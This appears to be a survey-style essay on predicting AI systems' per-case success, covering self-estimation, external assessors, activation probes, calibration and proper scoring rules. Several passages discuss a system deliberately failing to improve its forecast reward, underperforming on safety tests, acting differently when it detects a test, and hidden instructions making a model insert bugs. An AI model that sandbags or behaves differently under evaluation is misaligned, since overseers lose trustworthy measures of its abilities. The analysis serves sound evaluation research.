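Self-estimation would have a lasting advantage if a system had information about its own abilities that nobody else could get. Moran and Whiting tested for this by asking 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, then comparing each model's replies with its results. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. When one model said it could answer and another said it couldn't, the confident one was hardly more likely to do better, and even that small effect disappeared after adjusting for overall ability. A model's replies predicted another model's success about as well as they predicted its own.

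The models could answer only yes or no, which may have hidden some finer self-knowledge. A simple classifier provides some evidence of this. It used surface features of the text a model wrote while judging its confidence, and it matched or beat the model's final yes or no on three of the six benchmarks. The classifier still requires the model to write that text first.

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) compares self-prediction with outside prediction. The researchers trained two language models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct. Qwen predicted Llama's correctness better than Llama did. Both models were given the answers, so Qwen may have done better just because it had more factual knowledge. The researchers therefore repeated the test without the answers, which also made it anticipative, and again found little evidence that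 a model has special information about its own correctness.

Factual recall does seem to be an exception. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) compares predictors trained on a model's own internal activations with predictors trained on another model's activations for the same question. Over whole test sets, a model's own activations gave no consistent advantage. But models succeed or fail together on roughly three-quarters or more of questions, so information about one is often good enough to predict another. On factual questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. In mathematics they had none. This is plausible, because models can differ in which facts they have retained, while a difficult calculation is probably difficult for most of them.

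Much of what a system can report about its chances of success is information about the question, which an outside assessor can learn from thousands of results from other systems. *Predictable artificial intelligence* (Zhou et al.) points out that a system estimating its own success has only what it learned in its own training.

### Auditors and conflicting goals

An outsider may want a standalone predictor even if self-estimation is slightly more accurate. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note that external auditors can build assessors themselves, including for data that the developer didn't use in training. Auditors can also choose what to predict, such as whether a reply will be toxic. A language model's probabilities are for the next piece of text, so they don't estimate toxicity even if they are well calibrated. An auditor who relied on the system's own estimates could also be misled, since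 a developer could train the system to sound more confident without making it more capable.

Zhou and colleagues make a further argument in *Predictable artificial intelligence*: a system that must both perform and predict its performance has conflicting goals. It could become more predictable by becoming worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a developer rewards a system with

reward = o + w × (1 − (f − o)²)

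where o is 1 for success and 0 for failure, f is the system's forecast, and w is the weight on accurate forecasting. Take a hard task on which the system has a 30% chance of success. If it tries and forecasts 0.3, its expected reward is 0.3 + 0.79w. If it fails on purpose and forecasts 0, its reward is w. When w is 1, trying is better, by 1.09 to 1. When w is 2, deliberate failure is better, by 2 to 1.88. In general, deliberate failure pays on any task with a chance of success below 1 − 1/w, so with a weight of 1 or less it never pays.

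The conflict is therefore real but avoidable, at least in this simple form. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small language model to play a text game about household tasks while stating its confidence at each step. The training rewarded both success and accurate confidence, with equal weight in the basic version. Expected calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before. This is direct evidence that better self-estimates need not reduce performance, though the result needs repeating because each version had only one training run.

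The agent had mostly learned to recognise from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. In a separate test on recorded attempts from three environments, training raised the AUROC of the model's confidence from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. A predictor using only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained model's confidence in two of the three environments.

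Zhou and colleagues also raise the problem that the system's reports influence the people who use it, which choosing the right weight doesn't solve. If developers reward a system when users approve of it or keep using it, the system might be rewarded more for an inflated forecast than for an accurate one. The overconfidence in recent experiments doesn't show that this has happened, since a model that never learned how often it fails could be just as overconfident.

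Better self-estimation may also be dangerous. Barkan and colleagues point out that an agent carrying out a cyberattack would be harder to detect if it could avoid actions likely to fail. A system aiming for a particular score below its true ability on a safety test would also need to know which questions it could answer. The overconfidence Barkan and colleagues measured would make it miss that score by a noticeable margin. Training a system to predict its own performance accurately could remove that protection, whereas an auditor can keep an external assessor's predictions from the system.

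## Is observing behaviour from outside enough?

Observing behaviour from outside is often enough for familiar kinds of question. A predictor that uses only a language model's past scores can do about as well as one that uses the model's internal activations. Internal access helps more when the questions are on a new topic, although the evidence for this comes mostly from factual recall. Both kinds of predictor can be wrong if the system behaves differently on tests than in ordinary use, or if its developer changes it after the tests.

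### What an outsider has to work with

A company that rents a language model over the internet usually can't see its weights or training data. An auditor or regulator may be able to demand more access, but often starts with the same access as the company. If one auditor's predictor is based on the model's observed behaviour, a second auditor can check it by repeating the work.

Even with full disclosure, models would still be hard to compare. Two developers could each report 100 billion parameters when one model uses all of them for every piece of text and the other uses a small fraction. The weights themselves are an even less convenient description. *Universal Model Routing for Efficient LLM Inference* (2025), which is about choosing the model that should answer each prompt, describes each model by its performance on a subset of prompts, after considering and rejecting the full list of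 its trained parameters as a description.

### A new model's scores as its description

Pacchiardi and colleagues had tried the same kind of description in 2024, to predict success on single instances. Their method needs a table of old results, in which many earlier models have a score of 0 or 1 on the same few thousand instances. It then has four steps:

1. Choose 100 of those instances as a reference set. Each earlier model's profile is its list of 100 scores on them.
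2. Train one assessor on every pairing of an earlier model with a training instance. Each record joins the model's profile to a numerical description of the instance, and the assessor learns to predict the score.
3. When a new model comes out, run it on the 100 reference instances and mark the answers. Those scores are its profile.
4. Give the assessor this profile and the description of a new instance. It returns a probability of success, even if nobody knows the right answer to the new instance.

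The researchers described each instance in two ways, as an embedding of its whole text, made with an OpenAI model, and as a list of its similarities to each of the 100 reference instances. Suppose the company that converts spreadsheet dates has "3rd of March 1998" and "03/04/98" in its reference set, and a new model gets the first right and the second wrong. The assessor can then predict success on "7th of June 2001", which resembles the first, and failure on "05/06/01", which resembles the second. In seven of the nine experiments, the set-up that performed best on validation data included similarities.

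The results came from two collections. HELM-Lite, a public benchmark, supplied 4,285 usable instances and the scores of 30 models. The researchers assembled the other, KindsOfReasoning, from 22 existing datasets with 37,529 instances, and ran 14 OpenAI models on it. They chose test models as different as they could from those used to build the assessor. On KindsOfReasoning, they built it with ten GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and tested it on four versions of GPT-4. On HELM-Lite, they tested it on eight models from Anthropic and Meta after building it with 22 models from other developers.

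They also tried several ways to pick the 100 instances. They described each candidate by its embedding, by which earlier models had passed it, or by difficulty estimates from item response theory, a statistical method from exam design. For each description, they either grouped similar candidates and took the most central one from each group, or used factor analysis to find a few hidden dimensions and took the candidates that scored highest on each. None of these methods clearly beat choosing at random. Accuracy stopped improving at about 100 reference instances, and in some validation tests at about 30.

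### Results on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

The most demanding comparison was with a specific assessor, which is trained on thousands of the new model's own results. On KindsOfReasoning, it used 26,270 scores for each new model, while the reference method used 100. Two simpler baselines each used only one of the reference method's two sources of data. One was trained on the earlier models' pooled results, and the other on the new model's 100 scores.

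When the test instances were a random sample from the same datasets, the specific assessor always predicted best, though usually by a small margin. The reference method matched or beat both simpler baselines in nearly every case, so the old models' records and the new model's 100 scores both helped. A buyer who has to evaluate a new release every few months can easily justify giving up a little accuracy to avoid some 26,000 test runs.

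The researchers then held out whole kinds of task, such as causal reasoning or legal questions. Every predictor generally became less accurate, and in four of these seven tests at least one simpler baseline beat the reference method. Some held-out tasks remained fairly predictable, including arithmetic in KindsOfReasoning. On others, even the specific assessor did poorly despite having thousands of the new model's scores, so more information about the model would not have been enough. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that the embeddings failed to capture what makes an instance hard, or that these models are inherently difficult to predict on unfamiliar tasks.

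The paper measures success only by AUROC, so a company that needs 99% certainty would have to check that the probabilities are calibrated before using them. The newest model in the experiments dates from January 2024, and none of the models worked as an agent with tools.

Later work supports the use of other models' records. *Generalized Correctness Models* describes a predictor trained on the results of eight language models. It was on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than eight separate predictors, each trained on one model, with the same total amount of data. It also worked on Qwen3-32B, whose results it had not been trained on, with an expected calibration error of 0.029, compared with 0.073 for the model's own token probabilities. It transferred less well to new datasets. But it used the answer as well as the question, so it was reactive.

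### Reading activations before the answer

Before a language model writes its first word, it converts the prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. A probe is a small predictor trained on these activations. It isn't behavioural because it uses the system's internal state, and it isn't standalone because the system must first process the prompt. It is anticipative only in the loose sense that it makes its prediction before the system writes an answer. It can still save most of the computation when answers are long.

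Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded the activations at the last piece of each question, then let the model answer. They averaged the activations for the questions it got right and, separately, for those it got wrong. The difference between the two averages is a direction, w, and μ is the midpoint between them. The probe's score for a new question with activations h is

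score(h) = (h − μ) · w / ‖w‖

which is positive when h lies on the side of the past successes. The score ranks questions but isn't a probability, so someone would have to convert it before the probe could be distributional. Training is cheap, and 160 questions were enough for robust results.

The researchers trained the probe on general trivia and tested it on five other sets of questions. They compared it with an assessor that used OpenAI embeddings and trained on the same trivia, and with the confidence that each model stated when asked. These are the AUROC values, averaged over the six models:

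| Test questions | Assessor | Stated confidence | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| General trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The assessor was better on trivia for five of the six models. The probe generalised much better to most new topics, although not for every model. For Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, the model's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.91 on simple sums, compared with 0.84 for the probe. On word problems, which take several steps of reasoning, no method was much better than chance.

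The probe's advantage may come from information in the activations about what this particular model knows, which no outsider could get from the question. Or the activations may simply describe the question better than the embedding does. Ashuach and colleagues provide some evidence for both explanations. On disputed factual questions, they found a modest advantage for a model's own activations. It was absent in the early layers and grew in the deeper ones, as one would expect if it came from the model retrieving stored facts. But over whole test sets, another model's activations usually predicted success about as well.

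That second finding is useful to auditors who can't see a commercial model's activations. They can run an open model on the same questions and train a predictor to estimate the commercial model's scores from the open model's activations. This predictor is behavioural because it needs only scores from the commercial model. However, Ashuach and colleagues trained and tested on the same datasets, so it is unclear whether predictors that use another model's activations would work as well on new topics as those that use the model's own.

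### Mathematics, code and longer reasoning

Activations can still contain information about success in mathematics, despite the failure on word problems. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes directly on mathematics and programming problems. For one small mathematics model, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a predictor that used only the words in the question. On programming problems the margins were smaller, and for one model the word-based predictor did slightly better. Word frequencies are a weak baseline, so these figures probably overstate how much worse prediction is without access to activations.

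A separate test compared the probes with a stronger baseline. The researchers assigned each problem to one of five model settings, based on the predicted chance of success and the cost. On a standard mathematics benchmark, the probes matched the 92% accuracy of the most capable setting at about 70% lower cost. They also gave a better tradeoff between accuracy and cost than a method that estimated each question's difficulty from embeddings. This is good evidence that access to activations can be useful, but only someone who runs all the candidate models can use them this way.

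The probes became less accurate when the model reasoned for longer. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with adjustable reasoning effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0% between the lowest and highest settings, while the probe's average AUROC over three benchmarks fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The exact size of that fall is doubtful because one benchmark has only 30 problems, and the model failed just two of them at high effort. But the rank correlation between predicted and actual success rates also fell, from 0.58 to 0.40, on a separate set of 2,975 competition problems.

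The word-based predictor's correlation also fell, from 0.42 to 0.25, so the problem isn't specific to probes. Plausibly, the more a model works out after reading a question, the less its state before that work can be used to predict its performance. A more flexible probe recovered much of the loss on the three benchmarks but did far worse on the competition problems. Lugoloobi and colleagues didn't test whether probes trained on mathematics work on code.

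Outsiders can also predict a model's performance after it has answered. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) describes a method of asking the model questions about its answer and training a simple predictor on the replies. This often matched or beat methods that read the model's hidden state. However, the predictor can't work without access to the system, and the customer pays for both the run and the extra questions.

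### When a system can tell that it is in a test

Past scores are useful only if the system behaves in ordinary use as it did in testing. Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to distinguish a test from ordinary use. It makes past scores misleading only if the system behaves differently as a result, for example by following safety rules more strictly when a prompt looks like a test.

Asking a model is a poor way to measure its evaluation awareness. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) compares probes with the models' own outward classifications for 11 open models. A probe on a model with one billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.873, the highest of all, but the model's own classifications were right only 50.8% of the time, about chance. The accuracy of these classifications didn't rise steadily with model size. Gemma 2-2B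 was right 77.0% of the time and the much larger Gemma 27B only 50.7%.

An outsider who had only questioned the one-billion-parameter model would have concluded that it couldn't tell the difference. Internal access corrects that mistake but doesn't show that the model acts on the difference. A high probe score might also reflect only recognisable wording in the test prompts.

Suppose a system succeeds on 95% of test instances but 80% of similar instances in ordinary use (these figures are invented). An assessor trained on the tests would predict about 95% success. It would also appear well calibrated on held-out instances, because those look like tests too. If the company scored a random sample of 200 live cases, it would find a success rate of about 80%, give or take roughly 6 points, which would reveal the gap without access to the weights.

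Live samples come too late when a single failure could do serious harm. An evaluator can instead write the same task in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like routine work, and compare the model's scores. This measures the change in behaviour directly, but only for the cues the evaluator thinks to vary. Probes could help find other cues by showing which prompts meant to look ordinary the model still represents as tests.

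If a developer trains a new model on the 100 reference instances, its profile will look like that of a much stronger model, and the assessor will overestimate its performance everywhere. An auditor can guard against this by drawing a new reference set at random from old records and keeping it private, since a random draw works about as well as a careful selection.

### Updates, prompts and tools

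Test results can also go out of date. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that some providers retire old versions as they release new ones, which forces customers to switch. The reference method works well for announced updates, because the customer can run 100 instances again and keep the same assessor. But a sample that small can miss a narrow fault. If an update breaks a date format that makes up 0.5% of cells, a random set of 100 has about a 61% chance of including no cells in that format.

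Unannounced changes are harder, because the customer doesn't know when to test again. One option is to ask the system the same questions at regular intervals. In the experiments with follow-up questions, the replies helped to tell different models apart and reliably showed when someone had used hidden instructions to make GPT-4o-mini give wrong answers or put bugs in code. So outside observation can detect some undisclosed changes.

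A company that runs its own copy of the weights solves this problem more completely, since it decides when to change the model and can check that the file hasn't changed. Customers of a hosted model could get much of this benefit from fixed version numbers and notice of changes, which don't require the developer to reveal any weights.

A fixed model can still be part of a changing system. Suppose the spreadsheet company adds an instruction to read "03/04/98" as an American date. The weights stay the same, but some conversions that used to be right are now wrong. A probe would receive different activations, because the model reads the instruction along with the cell, but the company would have to score new cases to find out whether the probe's predictions were still accurate. An assessor that receives only the cell would make the same predictions as before until the company retrained it on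 results from the new set-up.

Access to the model helps least with problems caused by its tools. If the company connects the model to a calendar service and that service starts returning the wrong year, neither the old scores nor the activations before the first call contain any sign of the fault, so the service's error log would be more useful to the company than the model's weights.

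## Why predict single cases, and why with probabilities?

Unlike a single average, predictions for each case let people decide which cases to give a system, and can be averaged to forecast its performance on a new mix of cases. Probabilities also distinguish a system that is always mediocre from one that is either excellent or useless. But single-case scores can be noisy and expensive to collect, and someone who needs only a total may do as well with a simple random sample.

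### How much do the details of a case add?

An early measurement comes from the Animal-AI Olympics, the 2019 competition in which the agents Juohmaru and Sparklemotion had similar success rates but very different strengths. In *Not a Number*, Burnell and colleagues took the results of 68 agents on 99 of the simplest tasks, where the agent only had to reach a reward in an open arena. They recorded the reward's size, distance and colour, and whether it was in front of or behind the agent and to its left or right. They used three-quarters of the results to build predictors and the rest to stand in for deployment.

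| Predictor | Brier score | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|
| Always predicts success | 0.453 | 0.453 |
| Success rate of all agents together | 0.248 | 0.496 |
| Each agent's own success rate | 0.176 | 0.349 |
| Agent's identity and all task features | 0.148 | 0.293 |
| Agent's identity and three task features | 0.154 | 0.302 |

The last two predictors are decision trees, and the three features are size, distance and front or behind. Most of the improvement over the overall success rate came from knowing which agent was running. The task features reduced the Brier score by a further 0.028, or 16%, and three of them did nearly as well as the full set. Across all agents, no feature correlated with success more strongly than 0.20. A decision tree can still use these features, because it can learn that one agent fails when rewards are distant and another doesn't.

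The features look more valuable in the error rates that the paper also reports, which are 33.6% for predictions from each agent's own success rate and 19.7% for the tree with all the features. This comparison probably overstates the tree's advantage. The predictor based on the overall success rate had an error rate of 48.0%, worse than the 45.3% for always predicting success. This couldn't happen if it always chose the more likely outcome, so it seems to have guessed at random in proportion to the success rate. The agent-based predictor probably did the same, which would have raised its error rate.

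The tree also helps decide what to test next. The competition had no results for the agent y.yang at some combinations of reward size and distance. The tree gave the agent a nearly 100% chance of success at some of these combinations and a borderline chance at others. If the tree's confidence is justified, new tests are more informative at the borderline combinations.

### From single cases to a new average

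Suppose the company that uses a language model to convert spreadsheet dates has tested it on a random sample of cells. The format is clear in 90% of them and ambiguous in 10%, as in "03/04/98". The model converts 99% of the clear cells correctly and 59% of the ambiguous ones, so its average is 95%. The company then buys an old archive in which half the cells are ambiguous. If the success rates for the two formats stay the same, the expected average on the archive is

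0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.59 = 0.79

If each type of case makes up a share q of all cases and has a chance of success p, the expected average is the sum of q × p over all the types. If every case has its own prediction, the expected average is the mean of the predictions.

The calculation doesn't work in reverse. If the company knew only the 95% average and the original shares, the success rate on ambiguous cells could be anywhere from 50% to 100%, and the average on the archive anywhere from 75% to 97%. More testing on the original mix would narrow these ranges only if the company recorded the results by format.

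When Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed assessors, they listed this kind of aggregation as one use. Zhou and colleagues point out that one can also search the predictions for the worst or best case. For example, a fleet operator could apply a predictor to tomorrow's planned journeys and find the one most likely to fail.

Burnell and colleagues use a simpler correction for the mix of cases. They divide the tasks into cells by features such as reward size and distance, calculate an agent's success rate in each cell, and average over the cells that contain results. They call this average the agent's capability. Once each cell has enough results, adding a thousand easy tasks to one of them barely changes the average. Across the 68 agents, capability had a correlation of 0.96 with the ordinary success rate, so the correction made little difference in this competition. It would have mattered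 more if the tasks had been mostly easy or mostly hard.

The accuracy of an average of predictions depends on how well calibrated they are. When predictions are too high about as often as they are too low, the errors mostly cancel out over a large archive. But if a predictor is 5 percentage points too optimistic about ambiguous cells, and these make up half the archive, its average will be 2.5 points too optimistic, however large the archive is.

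### Always mediocre, or excellent half the time

Suppose two programs summarise documents, and each summary is scored from 0 to 1. The first program scores 0.5 every time. The second scores 0 half the time and 1 the other half. A predictor that returns only the expected score gives 0.5 for both, although the second program never scores 0.5. An editor who plans to improve every summary by hand might choose the first program, but the second is better for an editor who can recognise a bad summary at a glance and rewrite it from scratch.

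A system's stated confidence is ambiguous in the same way. *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks* (Hsu, Braylan and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier researchers who noticed that "50% confident" about a long answer could mean either an even chance that the whole answer is right or certainty that half of it is.

To avoid this, Hsu and colleagues predict each quality score directly and add a 95% prediction interval, a range that should contain the actual score 95% of the time. They tested the approach on eleven sets of tasks, including translation, summarising and writing code. Simple regression models predicted the scores well when trained on as few as 16 scored examples. A language model judge was less consistent. All these predictors are reactive, since they receive the output as well as the input. Hsu and colleagues expected the output to make prediction easier,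 and none of their intended uses needed a prediction before the output existed.

An interval still leaves out part of the distribution. It would be a single point for the program that always scores 0.5 and would run from 0 to 1 for the erratic program. But a program whose scores were spread evenly along the scale would have almost the same interval as the erratic one, and only the full distribution would show that the erratic program's summaries are never mediocre.

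Hsu and colleagues also report the continuous ranked probability score, which can compare whole distributions. For every point on the scale, it takes the predicted probability that the score is at or below that point, subtracts 1 if the actual score is at or below it and 0 otherwise, and squares the difference. It then adds up the squares along the scale, and a lower total is better. For the erratic program, a confident forecast of 0.5 gets 0.5, and a forecast of equal chances of 0 and 1 gets 0.25. When the only possible scores are 0 and 1, the measure is identical to the Brier score.

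### Scoring rules that reward accurate probabilities

The Brier score is strictly proper, so a forecaster gets the best expected score only by giving the true probability. To see why, suppose the true probability of success is p and the forecast is f. The expected score is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, and (f − p)² is zero only when f equals p.

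Absolute error looks similar but isn't proper. Its expected value is p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, which falls as f rises whenever p is above 0.5, so a forecaster who believes the chance is 60% would do best to say 100%. In the Animal-AI results, always predicting success has a lower mean absolute error (0.453) than giving the overall success rate (0.496), but the overall rate has a far better Brier score. A developer who chose predictors by absolute error would favour ones that round their probabilities to 0 or 1.

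The logarithmic score, another strictly proper rule, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a predictor gives a 99% chance of success and the system fails, its Brier score is 0.98, about four times the 0.25 for a 50% forecast. Its logarithmic score is 4.6, nearly seven times the 0.69 for a 50% forecast, and it would be infinite if the predictor had given success a 100% chance. The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes less because, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues note, it gives equal weight to every cut-off that a user might apply.

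Predictors that can simulate possible results but can't state a probability for each can still be scored with a proper scoring rule. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a language model with this limitation and gives an unbiased way to estimate its Brier score from two samples.

### Calibration and refinement

Two predictors can have the same Brier score for different reasons. To find the reason, group the cases by their forecast. If group k contains n of the N cases, and has forecast f and observed success rate s, then

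B = Σ (n/N)(f − s)² + Σ (n/N)s(1 − s)

where both sums run over the groups. The first sum is the calibration loss, which is zero when every forecast matches its group's success rate. The second is the refinement loss, which is zero when every group contains only successes or only failures.

Suppose a predictor gives 60 cells a 0.9 chance of success and 40 cells a 0.3 chance. The model converts 48 of the first group and 8 of the second correctly, for observed success rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The calibration loss is 0.01 and the refinement loss is 0.16, for a Brier score of 0.17. The company can remove the calibration loss by replacing 0.9 with 0.8 and 0.3 with 0.2. This doesn't change the refinement loss, because the same cells stay in the same groups. To reduce the refinement loss, the company needs a predictor that uses better information about the cells or makes better use of the existing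 information.

We can also describe the second sum by how much the grouping helps. The success rate over all 100 cells is 56%, so a predictor that gave 0.56 every time would have a Brier score of 0.246. Grouping the cells reduces that by 0.086, to 0.16. Statisticians call this reduction the resolution. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) uses calibration error and resolution to compare language models' ratings of their own tasks. Some of these ratings, such as how much effort a task needs, are not probabilities. The paper first derives a probability of success from each rating, then measures how well that probability separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

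This calculation is misleading for small groups. If a perfectly calibrated predictor gives 0.8 to ten cells, the observed rate will often be 0.7 or 0.9 by chance. The expected calibration loss for such a group is 0.8 × 0.2 / 10 = 0.016, more than the real miscalibration in the spreadsheet example. An evaluator therefore needs many cases per group before concluding that the predictor is miscalibrated.

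### Chance and ignorance

A high refinement loss can have two causes. The first is chance in the outcome, which statisticians call aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose the language model generates its words partly at random and converts each ambiguous date correctly 70% of the time. Even a perfect predictor, which would forecast 0.7 for every such date, would have an expected Brier score of 0.7 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.21.

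The second cause is the predictor's lack of information, or epistemic uncertainty. Suppose instead that the model always reads ambiguous dates in the American order, and that 70% of them come from American authors. It gets all of those right and all the others wrong. A predictor without information about who wrote each date would again forecast 0.7, with perfect calibration and a Brier score of about 0.21, while one given each author's nationality could reach a score of zero.

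Running the system twice on each case distinguishes these situations. Two independent runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so half the observed disagreement rate estimates the lowest expected Brier score any predictor could achieve on those cases. When the model chooses at random, its two runs disagree on 42% of the dates, so the lowest expected score is 0.21. When it always reads dates in the American order, the runs never disagree, and the lowest expected score is zero. The Animal-AI table includes no such comparison, so some of the remaining 0.148 could come from chance and some from ignorance.

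*Blind Spots* asked models to forecast their success on command-line tasks and compared each forecast with several attempts at the same task. A hundred attempts at ten tasks give a lot of information about those tasks but test only ten forecasts. *Blind Spots* therefore estimated the margin of error by resampling whole tasks 1,000 times, keeping all the attempts at each task together. Treating every attempt as a separate case would have made the results look too certain.

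Whether something counts as chance also depends on which conditions are held fixed. If only the road is fixed, for example, a car can drive it twice and meet different pedestrians. Zhou and colleagues define unpredictability as the lowest expected score that a family of predictors can achieve within a given budget, such as a limit on data or computing power. If a system and its surroundings followed fixed rules exactly, a predictor with no such limits could in theory score zero, but finding that predictor might be impossible in practice.

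### Which error should an assessor learn to predict?

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested whether an assessor predicts a measure, such as a system's squared error, best when it is trained on that same measure, which is the natural choice. They used twenty problems with tabular data. Ten required a numerical estimate, such as a house price, and ten required a choice between two classes, such as fraud or no fraud. For each problem, they trained up to 255 versions of tree-based models and recorded each version's results on test cases. They trained assessors on 70% of those cases and had them make predictions for the rest. One assessor predicted the target measure directly, while another predicted a different measure, which a formula then converted to the target measure.

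For the numerical problems, the measures were absolute error, squared error and a logistic error,

L = 2 / (1 + e^(−B|d|)) − 1

where d is the difference between the estimate and the truth, and B is a constant that makes L equal 0.5 when the error is of average size. L never exceeds 1, so an enormous error counts for little more than a large one. The researchers also tried versions of all three measures that recorded whether the estimate was too high or too low.

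They judged the assessors by rank correlation, which measures how well the predictions match the order of the actual errors. With XGBoost, a widely used decision-tree method, they counted the problems where each approach was clearly better. When the target was squared error, training on the logistic error instead had eight more wins than losses across the ten problems. When the target was absolute error, the margin was three. Recording the direction of the error made the assessors worse, even though it provides more information. Training on squared errors with their direction and then discarding the direction lost on nine problems and tied on the other. Positive and negative errors average out near zero, so these assessors predicted errors that were too small.

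In the classification problems, the assessors predicted how good each classifier's probabilities would be. Training the assessors on the logarithmic score gave better predictions of the quadratic score (a rescaled Brier score) on eight of the ten problems, and of the spherical score, another proper scoring rule, on nine.

The numerical results may be due to squared error penalising outliers twice, once in the measure itself and again when the assessor trains on it. Extreme errors are often due to chance, so an assessor learns little from fitting them closely. However, the improvements were often smaller than one would expect from the number of wins.

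The experiments also can't show whether the converted numbers are the right size, because they use rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the predictions. A formula that turns a larger absolute error into a larger squared error leaves that order unchanged. In the earlier energy example, the household with rare but large errors has an average absolute error of 0.4. Squaring that gives 0.16, far below its actual average squared error of 4. Converted predictions may therefore be good enough for deciding which households to check first but badly wrong for estimating the cost of the errors.

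### How sure is the estimate for one prompt?

A forecast of 0.8 based on thousands of similar cases deserves more trust than a forecast of 0.8 based on five. Maia Polo, Nematzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Rich Insights from Cheap Signals*, estimate how well each model handles each prompt and attach a confidence interval to the estimate. Human ratings are too expensive to collect for every prompt, so the method combines a few of them with many ratings from language models. It describes each model by its level on ten hidden skills, each prompt by how much it demands those skills, and each rater by how much weight they give to them. A model's capability on a prompt, as a particular rater sees it, is the sum over the ten skills of

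skill of the model × demand of the prompt × weight for the rater

The researchers first fit all of this to the language models' ratings. They then freeze the skills and demands and use the human ratings only to learn the human weights and the boundaries between adjacent ratings. This gives a probability for each possible human rating, so the method is distributional.

In tests on image generation and written answers, 10% of the human ratings were enough to find reliable differences between models on particular categories of prompt. The researchers also withheld all the human ratings for one model at a time and predicted its average result from the values for single prompts. The predictions were close to the true averages, which supports building averages from single cases, although two of the three benchmarks included only four models.

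Maia Polo and colleagues used all the human ratings from LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, to compare Llama 3.3 70B with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Llama was significantly better on about 8% of prompts. On another 24%, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. They conclude that Llama could replace Gemini on about 32% of prompts with no loss. The 24% don't justify that conclusion, because an interval can include zero when there are too few data to detect a difference.

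These intervals also differ from the prediction intervals that Hsu and colleagues use. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty about a model's underlying capability, and it narrows as ratings accumulate. Someone about to rely on a single answer needs a prediction interval, which shows where the next score is likely to fall and can only narrow to the limit set by chance in the outcome. Even as measures of uncertainty about capability, this method's intervals are somewhat too narrow, because they leave out any error from the first stage of fitting. An optional third stage often makes the predictions more accurate, but it invalidates the intervals.

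### Noisy scores, unreliable graders and totals

One objection is that single-case scores are too unreliable for such detailed predictions. If a grader marks 5% of conversions wrongly at random, a conversion with a 90% chance of being right has only an 86% chance of being marked right, and the lowest possible expected Brier score for it rises from 0.09 to 0.12. Zhou and colleagues allow for this in their framework, where the score can vary even when the system's behaviour is fixed, especially if people assign it.

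Random mistakes of this kind add noise to the predictions, and using more raters can reduce them. Research by Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology found that the usual three to five raters per example are too few and that reliable results need at least ten, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks systematically ignore how humans disagree, Google study finds*. About 1,000 ratings in total can be enough if the evaluator divides them well between examples and raters. An evaluator who wants only the majority's verdict does better with more examples and fewer raters for each. When raters disagree because their opinions differ, the distribution of their ratings is a more faithful target than a single score treated as correct.

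Systematic mistakes are more serious because an assessor will learn them. If a grader gives long answers higher scores, the assessor will predict high scores for questions that tend to get long answers. Hsu and colleagues cite evidence that language models acting as graders favour their own outputs and misjudge answers to questions they can't solve. A grader can agree well with people overall and still be wrong on difficult cases, where a single-case prediction would be most useful. An evaluator should check the grader separately on these cases before training an assessor on its scores.

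The sceptic's case is stronger when only the total matters. If future cells come from the same mix as past ones, the company can score a random sample of 1,000 past cells instead of using an assessor. With a success rate around 90%, its estimate will usually be within 2 percentage points of the truth. An assessor that was 3 points too optimistic would give a worse answer. Even if the mix changes, a success rate for each date format may be enough if the company knows how common each format will be.

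Single-case predictions can still make a random sample more efficient. The company could average the assessor's predictions over all the new cells, then correct that figure by the average gap between prediction and outcome in a small scored sample. The correction removes any average overestimate, and the margin of error depends on how much the gaps vary rather than how much the scores do. As a rough guide, the Animal-AI figures suggest that the relevant variance for a known agent would fall from about 0.176 to 0.148, so an evaluator could score about 16% fewer tasks for the same margin of error. That saving may be too small to justify building an assessor for this purpose alone.

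## How does a prediction become a decision to deploy?

To turn a predicted probability into a decision, a deployer needs to know what a correct answer, an error and a refusal are each worth. Those values set a threshold for the predicted chance of success, and the system handles only the cases above it. If too few cases clear the threshold to repay the cost of running the system, or if past results don't support the probabilities, the system isn't ready to deploy.

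### From costs to a threshold

Suppose a company uses a language model to answer customers' requests and can pass any request to a member of staff. A correct answer gains g, an error loses c, and passing a request to staff is worth h, which is negative if their time costs money. If the model has a probability p of answering correctly, using it has an expected value of pg − (1 − p)c. This is greater than h when

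p > (c + h) / (g + c)

If a correct answer gains 1, an error loses 4, and passing the request on counts as 0, the model's success rate must exceed 0.8, which means more than four correct answers for every error.

Suppose the company expects 1,000 requests, which a predictor divides into three groups:

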